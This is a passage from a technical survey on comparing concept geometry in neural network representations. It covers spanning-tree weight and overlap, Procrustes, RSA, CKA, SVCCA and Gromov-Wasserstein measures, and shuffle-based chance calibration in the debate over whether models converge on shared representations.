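Two weights are comparable only if they are in the same units. Raw activations and SAE reconstructions share units, so a lower weight for the reconstructions means a shorter tree, and rescaling each separately would hide the change. Latent codes have different units. Dividing each weight by the mean distance in its own representation removes the units, but also any overall expansion or contraction. In the example, the mean edge is 0.62 of the mean distance both before and after halving the coordinates. This ratio can show whether the spacing became more uneven, but not whether the clusters moved closer together. Dividing by the typical cluster width in each representation would be better for comparing separation in activations and codes.

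Different numbers of clusters are harder to correct for. A common remedy is to use the mean edge length, $W/(m-1)$, which Onnela, Chakraborti and colleagues call the normalized tree length in *Dynamic asset trees and portfolio analysis*. This removes the direct effect of having more edges, but extra clusters in the same region also make the edges shorter. Twelve months evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 have a weight of 5.7 and a mean edge length of 0.52. Keeping every second month lowers the weight only to 5 but nearly doubles the mean edge length to 1, so the correction makes the comparison worse here.

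Adding a cluster can lower the weight of the minimum spanning tree. For three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, the tree has a weight of 2. With a fourth point in the centre, the tree has three edges of about 0.58 each, for a total of about 1.73.

The safest approach is to use the same labelled clusters in both representations. If an algorithm finds 20 clusters in one and 15 in the other, a researcher can repeatedly draw 15 of the 20 at random and average the weight across draws, though the two sets may still cover different words.

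### Noise, outliers and near-ties

Centroids estimated from few tokens look further apart than they are, which raises the MST weight. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, equal noise in the centroids adds about the same amount to every squared distance. Adding 4 to each squared distance in the example would raise the weight from 16 to 18.2 without changing which edges are in the tree. Comparisons of MST weight between representations should therefore use the same number of tokens per cluster.

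A single outlier can have a much larger effect, because the tree must reach every point. Adding a sixth centroid at (100,4) would add an edge of length 90 and raise the weight to 106. Such a centroid might represent a cluster of the unusually large activations at the start of a text. It helps to report the longest edge's share of the weight and to repeat the calculation without the cluster responsible. But a long edge can also mark a real gap between two groups, as CD does in the original example, where it accounts for 44% of the weight.

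Onnela and colleagues tested an alternative that keeps the $m-1$ shortest links whether or not they connect all the points. They moved a four-year window of stock prices forward one month at a time, so neighbouring windows shared about 98% of their trading days. On average, 94.8% of the shortest links remained from one window to the next, compared with 82.6% of the tree edges. But the shortest links may not show where groups of points lie relative to each other. In the five-point example, the four shortest links are DE, AB, BC and AC, none of which connects D or E to the other three points.

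Edges are most easily replaced when two candidates have nearly the same length. With D deleted, E is equally far from B and C. The tree uses CE if E moves up by 0.1 and BE if E moves down by 0.1. The two trees have the same weight but share only two of their three edges.

Resampling the data can show which edges of a tree are reliable. In *Spanning Trees and bootstrap reliability estimation in correlation based networks*, Tumminello, Coronnello and colleagues took data for 300 stocks, drew trading days at random with replacement, rebuilt the tree 1,000 times and counted how often each original edge came back. The average was 63%, with 68% for edges within an economic sector and 47% for edges between sectors. Some edges between highly correlated stocks were unreliable, while some between weakly correlated ones came back every time. This makes sense if reliability depends on how close the next-best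 link is. *Bootstrap validation of links of a minimum spanning tree* (2018) also finds that noise affects some regions of a tree more than others, but describes the trees in both of its cases as fairly robust.

For concepts, the equivalent is to resample the sentence templates, recompute the centroids and rebuild the tree. If the financial results also hold for concepts, the least reliable edges will be those between larger groups of clusters, which matter most for the global arrangement.

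Exact ties cause a different error. In the idealized case of one latent per month, the twelve codes are equidistant, so each of the roughly 62 billion possible trees on them would be a minimum spanning tree. The software must pick one by an arbitrary rule. You and colleagues start from the first item and prefer the lowest-numbered candidate, which here would link every month to the first. Two SAEs with such codes would get an MST overlap of 1, although neither set of codes has any arrangement to compare. Breaking ties at random, separately for each representation, would bring the expected overlap down to the chance level of 0.17.

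## Alignment measures between two representations

Alignment measures use all the distances between clusters, while MST overlap and neighbour overlap use only a few. Most alignment measures start from two matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per item, such as the twelve month centroids from two models. Corresponding rows must stand for the same item, but the matrices can have different numbers of columns. The measures differ mainly in which changes they ignore, because two representations can have the same arrangement even if one is shifted, rotated or larger.

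### Procrustes disparity

Procrustes analysis lays one set of points over the other and measures the mismatch that remains:

1. Subtract the mean row from each matrix, so that both sets of points are centred on the origin.
2. Find the rotation $R$ that brings $Y$ as close as possible to $X$. Most software also allows reflections.
3. Add up the squared distances between matched points.

For centred matrices, the result is

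$$P(X,Y)=\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\lVert X-YR\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\sum_i s_i$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The $s_i$ are the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$, which measure how strongly the two sets of points vary together along matched pairs of directions. If one matrix has fewer columns, adding columns of zeros makes the widths equal without changing any distance.

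This version counts a difference in size as a mismatch. The `procrustes` function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, removes that difference by scaling each centred matrix so that its squared entries sum to 1. It then rescales the second matrix to fit the first. The disparity becomes $1-(\sum_i s_i)^2$, where the $s_i$ come from the scaled matrices, and lies between 0 and 1. SciPy's `orthogonal_procrustes` function neither centres nor rescales the matrices.

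Papers don't always make clear which version of Procrustes analysis they used. The formula in Sun and colleagues includes a shift and a rotation but no rescaling. However, their nine disparities all lie between 0.15 and 0.63, while the spanning trees over the same clusters have weights of about 55 to 199. Disparities that small are unlikely at that scale, so they probably used a rescaled version.

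### RSA and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't move the points at all. It computes the distance between every pair of items in $X$, does the same in $Y$, and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho\big(\{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\}_{i<j},\ \{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\}_{i<j}\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ is usually Spearman's, which compares only the rank order of the distances. A score of 1 means that both representations rank the pairs in the same order from closest to farthest. Stretching the distances unevenly doesn't affect the score if their order stays the same.

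*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) points out that RSA does not specify which distance or correlation to use. With cosine distances, centring the activations can change the score.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products between items instead of distances. The linear version, for centred matrices, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

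To calculate CKA, we centre both matrices, form the table of inner products between all pairs of items in each, and take the cosine of the angle between the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1. The squared distance between two items can be calculated from their inner products, so RSA and CKA use the same information. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) reports that they become equivalent when RSA includes an extra centring step.

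*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that CKA and Procrustes depend on the same singular values, but CKA uses the sum of their squares, $\sum_i s_i^2$, while Procrustes uses the plain sum, $\sum_i s_i$. Squaring gives the strongest shared directions much more weight. Suppose two representations share one direction with a total squared spread of 100, and each also has a second direction with a spread of 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other. Their CKA is 0.9999 and their rescaled Procrustes disparity is 0.02. If the calendar order of the months lay in the second direction, both scores would be nearly perfect even though the order in one representation was unrelated to the order in the other.

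### SVCCA

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) asks whether a linear map could turn one representation into the other:

1. Keep only the directions of greatest variance in each representation.
2. Find the weighted sum of $X$'s coordinates and the weighted sum of $Y$'s coordinates that correlate most strongly across items. Then find the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continue until $k$ pairs are found.
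3. Average the correlations $\rho_i$:

$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i$$

Step 2 gives the same result after any invertible linear map, even one that stretches a circle into a long thin ellipse. Khaous and Wisniewski write that Kornblith and colleagues proposed linear CKA in 2019 partly because this invariance is too permissive. If a measure doesn't distinguish directions of high variance from directions of low variance, trained and untrained networks can look alike. A variant called PWCCA weights each correlation by how much it contributes to the original representation.

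SVCCA is a poor choice for small sets of centroids. Twelve centred points vary in at most eleven independent ways. If we keep ten directions from each representation, the spaces they span must overlap in at least nine dimensions, so at least nine of the ten correlations are exactly 1. The average is then at least 0.9, even if the months in one representation are shuffled. The other measures also have chance scores that depend on the number of items and the width of the vectors, but the effect is rarely this large.

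### What each measure ignores

| Measure | Shift | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Needs matched items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes, no rescaling | ignores | ignores | counts | counts | yes |
| Procrustes, rescaled | ignores | ignores | ignores | counts | yes |
| RSA, Euclidean distances | ignores | ignores | ignores | counts | yes |
| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | ignores | counts | yes |
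| SVCCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores, within the directions kept | yes |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, raw distances | ignores | ignores | counts | counts | no |

The five points from the spanning-tree example show the effect of these differences. The column for SVCCA keeps both dimensions.

| Change | Procrustes, no rescaling | Procrustes, rescaled | RSA (Spearman) | CKA | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
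| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halve all coordinates | 24.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap the labels A and D | 110.5 | 0.81 | −0.23 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

The squared distances from the five points to their mean add up to 98.8. Halving the coordinates separates each point from its match by half its original distance from the mean, so the squared distances between matched points add up to a quarter of 98.8, or 24.7. This disparity is easier to interpret as a share of the total, here 25%, than as a raw number.

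Swapping A and D left the weight of the spanning tree unchanged, but it changes every alignment measure. Six of the ten distances change, and the shortest one, between D and E, becomes the second longest. SVCCA changes least because the swap moves A and D only along the line that joins them. The coordinate at right angles to that line stays the same for all five points, so one correlation is exactly 1, while the other is 0.43.

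In this example, allowing reflections as well as rotations reduces the unrescaled disparity left by the swap from 163.2 to 110.5. For twelve centroids in hundreds of dimensions, allowing reflections has no effect, because a rotation through one of the unused dimensions can give the same result as a reflection.

### The matching problem

All the scores for the swap assume that A in one representation corresponds to A in the other. If a clustering algorithm had assigned the letters as arbitrary labels, the two representations would be identical, and a disparity of 0.81 would come entirely from incorrect matching.

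Clusters can be mispaired when researchers discover them separately in two spaces, because HDBSCAN's cluster numbers carry no meaning from one run to another. Cluster 3 in the activations might contain mostly "March" while cluster 3 in the latent codes contains mostly "winter". The number of clusters can also differ. For the months in GPT-2 Small, Sun and colleagues found 22 clusters in the activations and 18 in the codes, and SciPy's Procrustes function doesn't accept sets of different sizes. They report considering only the labels of valid clusters, but they give no rule for pairing a cluster in one space with a cluster in the other. Their disparities may therefore reflect both a real rearrangement and arbitrary numbering, in unknown proportions.

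Labelled centroids avoid the problem because a label such as "March" identifies the same concept in both spaces. A researcher can match discovered clusters by their tokens, since every token has both an activation and a code. Counting the tokens each pair of clusters shares, then choosing the one-to-one pairing with the largest total, gives a match that doesn't depend on the geometry. With 22 and 18 clusters, at least four would have no partner, and the researcher should report their share of the tokens alongside the disparity.

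Trying every pairing and keeping the one with the lowest disparity is unreliable, because the best of many pairings can look convincing even when the arrangements are unrelated. Five points have 120 possible pairings, and twelve have about 479 million.

### Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Gromov-Wasserstein distance makes the search for a matching part of the measure. Given the distances $D$ within one set and $D'$ within the other, it is

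$$\mathrm{GW}(D,D')=\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the amount of item $i$ in the first set that the matching assigns to item $k$ in the second. Items usually have equal weight, and the amounts assigned for each item must add up to its weight. An item can be divided among several partners, so the two sets can have different sizes. A matching is good if items that are far apart in one set go to items that are equally far apart in the other.

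Finding the best matching is hard because the search can get stuck in a solution that no small change improves. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, make the search smoother by adding a term that favours spread-out assignments. They run it 500 times with different strengths of that term and random starting points. They don't use the true labels in the search, only to compute the matching rate, which is the share of items assigned mainly to their correct counterpart. They report results for the matching with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein distance and the one with the highest matching rate.

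For the five points with A and D swapped, the distance is zero because the arrangement hasn't changed, and the matching rate is 60% because the method correctly assigns A to D. After halving, the distance is 9.88. Dividing each set of distances by its maximum first would reduce it to zero. Sun and colleagues do this when they use a version of the measure to track changes to latent codes.

*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) shows how much the matching rate can add to RSA. It collected similarity ratings for 93 colours from people with typical colour vision and from two language models, which received the colours as hexadecimal codes. The comparison therefore uses the models' answers rather than their activations. The comparison also included LAB, a standard colour space.

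| Compared with typical human ratings | RSA (Spearman) | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Chance | not given | 1.1% |

GPT-4 and LAB have similar RSA scores but very different matching rates, and GPT-3.5 is below LAB on one measure and above it on the other. RSA can be moderately high when only the broad groups agree. Takahashi and colleagues found the same pattern with images of 1,854 objects. Models trained on images with captions matched up to about 20% of objects to the right human counterpart. Models trained on images alone matched single objects no better than chance, but they matched broad categories such as animals and vehicles more often than chance.

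A low matching rate does not always mean that the arrangements differ. If twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, 24 matchings reproduce every distance exactly: twelve rotations, each with or without reversing the order. Only one is correct, and a rotation by one month gets every month wrong. Real months aren't perfectly evenly spaced, but small irregularities may be all that identifies the correct rotation. The method works better for less symmetric arrangements. Matching large sets also takes a lot of computation, because standard solvers must work through a sequence of simpler matching problems, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains. The paper trains a model to reduce each new comparison to one such problem, though this is hardly necessary for a few dozen centroids.

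### How far the measures disagree

Alignment measures can give very different results for the same two representations. In an idealized SAE where every month has its own latent, all twelve codes are equally far apart. Comparing these codes with a perfect circle of activations gives a CKA of 0.43 and a rescaled Procrustes disparity of 0.82, regardless of how the months are labelled. Canonical correlation analysis without the first step of SVCCA gives 1, because a linear map can turn the codes into the circle. RSA gives no score because it correlates the two sets of pairwise distances, and a correlation is undefined when all the distances in one set are equal.

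The measures usually differ less on real data. Khaous and Wisniewski compared 27 representations of speech with an independent standard, the known acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Much of this agreement came from easy cases. Without the untrained networks and a network trained on images, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, and on English alone the correlation between RSA and Procrustes was only 0.64. But by all three measures, trained speech and audio models captured the vowel layout somewhat better than simple spectral features did.

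The choice of vowels mattered more than the choice of measure. The gap in RSA between trained models and spectral features was about 0.05, but two random selections of five English vowels gave gaps that differed by 0.15 on average. The rankings of the 16 remaining representations from two selections correlated at only 0.31 with five vowels, compared with 0.84 with fourteen. The number of vowels had no measurable effect on the average gap. These results come from speech, and the sizes may not carry over to concepts in language models. They still suggest that a result for the months should be repeated with other concepts before much effort goes into choosing between RSA and CKA.

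*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures on cases where the right answer was known or could reasonably be assumed. For example, networks trained on correct labels should resemble one another more than they resemble networks trained on random labels. No measure was best on every test. CKA ranked first for language models but eighth for vision and eleventh for graph networks, while RSA and SVCCA generally did not stand out.

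The results for one language model, BERT, on film reviews show how much depends on the test:

| Measure | Correlation with differences in the models' outputs | Separating models by how random their training labels were (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes, no rescaling | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Procrustes, rescaled | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.64 |

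All five measures do about equally well on the first test. On the second, the two versions of Procrustes score very differently, although they differ only in whether they first scale the representations to the same size. Size probably carried much of the information about the training labels. Klabunde and colleagues compared representations of single inputs, so their rankings of the measures may not hold for centroids.

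### Which measure for which question

- **Did the SAE move or shrink the clusters?** Procrustes without rescaling suits a comparison of activations with reconstructions, which share units. They also share coordinates, and later layers of the model read particular directions, so a rotation is itself a change. The squared distance between matched centroids before any alignment should be reported too.
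- **Do two representations have the same shape, whatever their size?** Rescaled Procrustes works for activations and codes, or for two models. It also leaves a mismatch for each item, which can show where the fit is worst.
- **Are the same pairs of concepts near and far?** RSA answers this most directly, provided the distances are not all nearly equal.
- **Do the strongest directions of variation agree?** CKA is sensitive to exactly this, so it should be repeated without the first few principal components.
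- **Could a linear map recover one representation from the other?** SVCCA can help here if there are many more items than directions kept.
- **Is the arrangement distinctive enough to identify the concepts without labels?** This is a question for Gromov-Wasserstein distance, together with the matching rate.

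## Correcting similarity scores for chance

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated representations would score. This chance level is close to zero for some measures but can exceed 0.9 for others, and it often rises with model size. The problem became important in a dispute about whether neural networks become more alike as they become more capable.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

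*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene, so a vision model and a language model that both represent the scene well should represent it as similar to the same other scenes.

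One reason to expect this is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Another is that a larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. But different inputs carry different information, which may prevent full agreement. Touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

The paper's main experiments used mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. In the first, 78 vision models processed the same photographs of places. Models that did well on other vision tasks had similar representations, while weaker models varied more. In the second, vision models processed images from Wikipedia and language models processed their captions. The score measured how many nearest neighbours a vision model and a language model had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models.

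The trend was very weak with CKA, so the results of Huh and colleagues were much stronger evidence for agreement about neighbours than for agreement about the whole arrangement.

### How width raises the chance level

Gröger, Wen and Brbić tested the hypothesis again in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They argue that much of the apparent convergence on global measures came from model size. Larger models usually have wider vectors and more layers, and both can raise a similarity score without real agreement between the models' representations.

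Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ represent the same $n$ items with random numbers that have nothing to do with each other. The numerator of CKA depends on the covariance between each coordinate of $X$ and each coordinate of $Y$. All the true covariances are zero, but an estimate from $n$ items is always slightly off. If every coordinate has a variance of 1, the expected square of each estimate is $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_x d_y$ of these squares, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the widths of the vectors, and they add up to

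$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde C\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

where $\tilde C$ is the matrix of estimated covariances. Dividing by the denominator of CKA leaves a chance level that grows with $d/n$, the ratio of width to sample size. For Gaussian vectors of equal width it is about $d/(n+d)$. This gives 0.5 when the width equals the number of items, and 0.89 when the width is eight times larger.

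The geometric reason is that random points in a high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart. Two sets of equidistant points have the same shape, no matter how the points in one set are matched to those in the other.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions. For linear CKA, the average score over every possible shuffle of the items is exactly

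$$\frac{\sqrt{r_X\, r_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad r_X = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of $X$ along its $i$-th principal component, and $r_Y$ is the same quantity for $Y$. The number $r$ counts the dimensions that the points effectively use. It is 2 for months evenly spaced on a circle and 11 for twelve equidistant points. The formula therefore gives $\sqrt{22}/11$, or 0.43, for a circle of months compared with an idealized SAE that has one latent per month. This is exactly the CKA of 0.43 that these two representations get when their labels are correct, so that score is no evidence of agreement.

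Width also matters in trained networks. Gröger and colleagues used the same 1,024 images to compare vision models from one family that differed only in width. The CKA that a pair needed to exceed chance rose with the two models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

Other measures respond differently:

- Procrustes similarity has a chance level that rises with width, as in CKA.
- RSA stays near zero, because it is a correlation between two lists of distances.
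- SVCCA depends little on width, because the number of directions it keeps is fixed, though small sets of items still inflate it.
- Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap keeps its chance level of $k/(n-1)$ at any width, which is 0.01 for $k=10$ and $n=1001$.

### How depth raises it further

Researchers usually don't know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. Many, including Huh and colleagues, therefore compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 10 layers each give 100 pairs, while models with 24 and 32 layers give 768.

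The highest of many chance scores is well above the average chance score. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 768 about 3.2. The actual gap is smaller because nearby layers resemble one another, but it still grows with the number of layers. When Gröger and colleagues simulated models with unrelated random layers, the highest CKA was greater with 128 layers than with two.

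Width and depth both bias scores in the direction that the Platonic hypothesis predicts. A plot of raw scores against model size could therefore slope upwards even if larger models were no more alike than smaller ones.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring the chance level directly. Their method, null calibration, works with any similarity measure:

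1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the items in the second model, so that each image is paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $K$ times, with a new shuffle each time. The paper recommends at least 200 shuffles.
5. Sort the $K$ shuffled results together with $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$. The threshold $c$ is the value at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$, counting from the lowest. With 500 shuffles and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 476th of 501 values.
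6. Rescale the observed score:

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\mathrm{obs}}-c}{1-c},\ 0\right)$$

A calibrated score of 0 means the observed score did not exceed the threshold, and a perfect score stays at 1. The shuffles also give a p-value of $(1+n)/(K+1)$, where $n$ is the number of shuffled results at least as high as $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$. With 500 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.002.

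Each shuffled result has to go through the same selection as the real one. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest calibrated score leaves some of the inflation, because the selection happens after the correction.

Suppose two Gaussian representations would have a CKA of 0.25 if measured on infinitely many items. With $n$ items, the expected raw score for a single pair of layers is roughly $(0.25n+d)/(n+d)$.

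| Width divided by sample size | Chance CKA | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

The raw score more than doubles although the true agreement never changes, and calibration recovers the true value each time. The last column uses the average chance score as the threshold; the real threshold would be slightly higher. Calibration also magnifies errors in the raw score, which makes calibrated CKA less precise for the widest models. In the last row, chance and a perfect score are only 0.11 apart, so an error of 0.01 in the raw score changes the calibrated score by 0.09.

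Shuffling also assumes that the items are interchangeable. If the data contain 50 sentences for each of the twelve months, shuffling individual sentences would scatter each month's sentences across the dataset. Almost any pair of models would beat that baseline, because both place sentences about the same month close together. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve such groups, which here means exchanging whole months.

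### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image-caption comparison on 1,024 pairs from the Wikipedia dataset. They compared 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models from five families, giving 204 model pairs. The ratio of width to sample size ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the chance level of CKA could vary widely.

All 204 pairs were more alike than chance, on both local and global measures. The dispute is therefore about whether agreement grows as models improve. For each measure, the researchers calculated the correlation between the capability of the language model and its similarity to the vision models:

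| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global trends weaken sharply, while the local ones barely change. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods. They found a similar contrast when comparing video models with language models, although neighbour overlap rose clearly only for the larger video models.

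The evidence against global convergence is less decisive than the evidence for local convergence. The paper describes calibrated CKA as showing no systematic increase, but a correlation of 0.45 is still a moderate trend. The result also depends on which models are included. On centred data, linear CKA is identical to the older RV coefficient, which the researchers computed for only four of the vision models. For those four, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31 after calibration. RSA would be a useful check because it is a global measure with almost no inflation to remove, but the paper's table of trends omits it.

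Local convergence also has limits. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that the trend in neighbour overlap weakens when the number of image-caption pairs grows from 1,024 to a million. This is probably because the models' representations have to match on finer differences in a larger collection. Chance can't explain the weakening, since the chance level for $k=10$ is at most 0.01 at both sizes. However, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend persists for newer language models if the captions are informative enough, and reports that its results hold with calibrated neighbour overlap.

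Gröger and colleagues also claim that models match in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart they are. Their evidence is a version of CKA that gives two items at distance $D$ a similarity of $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma$ at 0.1, most pairs of models scored no better than chance. But at that setting, two items at distance 1 have a similarity of $e^{-50}$, which is practically zero. If few items are closer than that, the score contains almost no information about distances. Raw scores near 1 for every pair of models suggest that this happened, so the claim needs a better test, though it may be right.

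### Separating scale from distance

You et al. replied in September 2026 that the local and global measures in this comparison differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are related, while CKA and Procrustes are global and also depend on how far apart the items are. If the local trend remains after calibration and the global trend doesn't, either difference could be the reason.

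Their solution is a two-by-two design:

| | Which items are related | Which items are related, and how far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap | The same, weighted by distance agreement |
| Global | MST overlap | The same, weighted by distance agreement |

MST overlap compares the links of the two spanning trees. In the weighted versions, a shared link counts less the more its length differs between the models, with a tolerance of $\tau$.

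You et al. used the same kinds of models, dataset and calibration, with 500 shuffles. On both unweighted measures, all 204 pairs of models were more alike than expected by chance, and larger models generally agreed more. The two measures ranked the pairs in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.968). They conclude that models converge on global relations as well as local ones.

Requiring the distances to match reduced the scores at about the same rate on both scales. The table gives the average calibrated score as a share of the unweighted one and the number of model pairs that stayed above chance after correction for multiple tests.

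| Tolerance $\tau$ | Local score kept | Global score kept | Local pairs above chance | Global pairs above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 204 | 201 |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 204 | 174 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 183 | 82 |

These percentages exaggerate how much the two models' distances differ. At $\tau=1$, a link's weight is the shorter of its two lengths divided by the longer, after both models' distances are put on a common scale. Keeping 85.6% of the score therefore suggests that the two lengths typically differ by about 15%. At $\tau=0.01$, a 3% difference cuts a link's weight to 0.05. That is a very strict standard for comparing a language model with a vision model, and nearly any two networks would fail it.

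The effect on the trend is more informative, because multiplying all the scores by the same factor would leave a rank correlation unchanged. You and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between model size and agreement within each family of models, then averaged across families:

| Models that vary in size | Scale | No distance weighting | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.1$ | $\tau=0.01$ | $\tau=0.0001$ |
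|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Local | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language | Global | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision | Local | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision | Global | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

Most of the trend has gone by $\tau=0.1$ for language models, but much of it remains even at $\tau=0.01$ for vision models. The individual correlations are rough because each family has only three to five models, but all four declines were larger than chance would explain in an exact test that shuffled model sizes within families. Distances seem to converge less than relations, though the gap depends on which type of model is getting larger.

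The pattern also held when You and colleagues changed the common scale for distances, replaced distances with cosine similarities, or used a metric that adapts to the shape of the data around each item. It appeared again in 143 pairs of video and language models, where both scores fell to about 29% of their unweighted values at $\tau=0.1$.

### How global is the spanning tree?

The claim about global relations depends on MST overlap being a global measure, but at least half of the tree's links join an item to its nearest neighbour. The tree links every item to its nearest neighbour, and one link can do this for at most two items, so a tree of 1,024 items has at least 512 such links out of 1,023.

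You et al. defend the measure in an appendix with an example of two separate groups of points on a line. For $k=10$, the groups are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and from 32 to 42. Each point's ten nearest neighbours are the other ten points in its group, so a graph of neighbour links splits into two disconnected pieces. The spanning tree has to join all the points, so it includes the link from 10 to 32. You et al. prove that a similar example exists for every $k$. They also accept that individual links in the tree can be short, and use "global" to mean that the links together connect the whole dataset.

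This proves that the tree contains information that neighbour links can miss, but that information may have little influence on the score. In the example, only one of the 21 links crosses the gap. If 1,024 items formed ten well-separated groups, nine of the 1,023 links would join different groups. We could completely rearrange the groups without changing the inside of any of them, and the MST overlap would still be above 0.99.

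The rank correlation of 0.968 is therefore ambiguous. You et al. read it as a sign that local and global convergence go together, but it would also arise if the two measures mostly counted the same links. Results from Shi et al. favour the second explanation, since the great majority of the shared links in their tests joined nearest neighbours. There were more of the remaining shared links than chance would predict, but their number did not clearly increase with model size. Vision and language models therefore appear to agree on some relations beyond nearest neighbours, but it remains unproven that this agreement grows with scale.

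A stronger test would replace each group of items with its centroid before building the tree. With ten groups, rearranging them could then reduce the score to zero.

### From captions to concepts

Gröger et al. and You et al. mainly compared vision models with language models, and neither tested how concept clusters are arranged inside language models. Each item was a single image or caption, and they represented a caption by averaging over all its tokens rather than by the activation of one word. Two language models could well agree more closely, since *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* finds that vision and language models are much less alike than models of the same type. But that paper also compares single inputs, so it does not show whether two language models place March and April in the same positions relative to the other months.

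Calibration is also necessary for concepts, and it matters more because there are so few of them. For twelve random Gaussian centroids in 4,096 dimensions, the expected CKA is 0.997, so a raw score of 0.99 between two models' month centroids could be worse than chance. If the months formed a perfect circle in both models, the average chance score would be only 0.18. The chance level for real centroids is probably somewhere in between, so researchers have to estimate it from their own data.

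Twelve centroids have more than enough possible orders for a permutation test, but five have only 120, so even a perfect match can't have a p-value below about 0.008. If the researcher also picked the layer, SAE or subset of months with the best score, they have to redo that selection for each shuffle.

Shuffled labels are also a weak baseline for comparing two language models trained on similar text, because both models learn its word statistics. A stricter baseline would be the similarity between each model and plain word embeddings trained on the same kind of text. If the two models are no more similar to each other than to the embeddings, word statistics may be enough to explain their similarity.

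## Comparing concept geometry across model families

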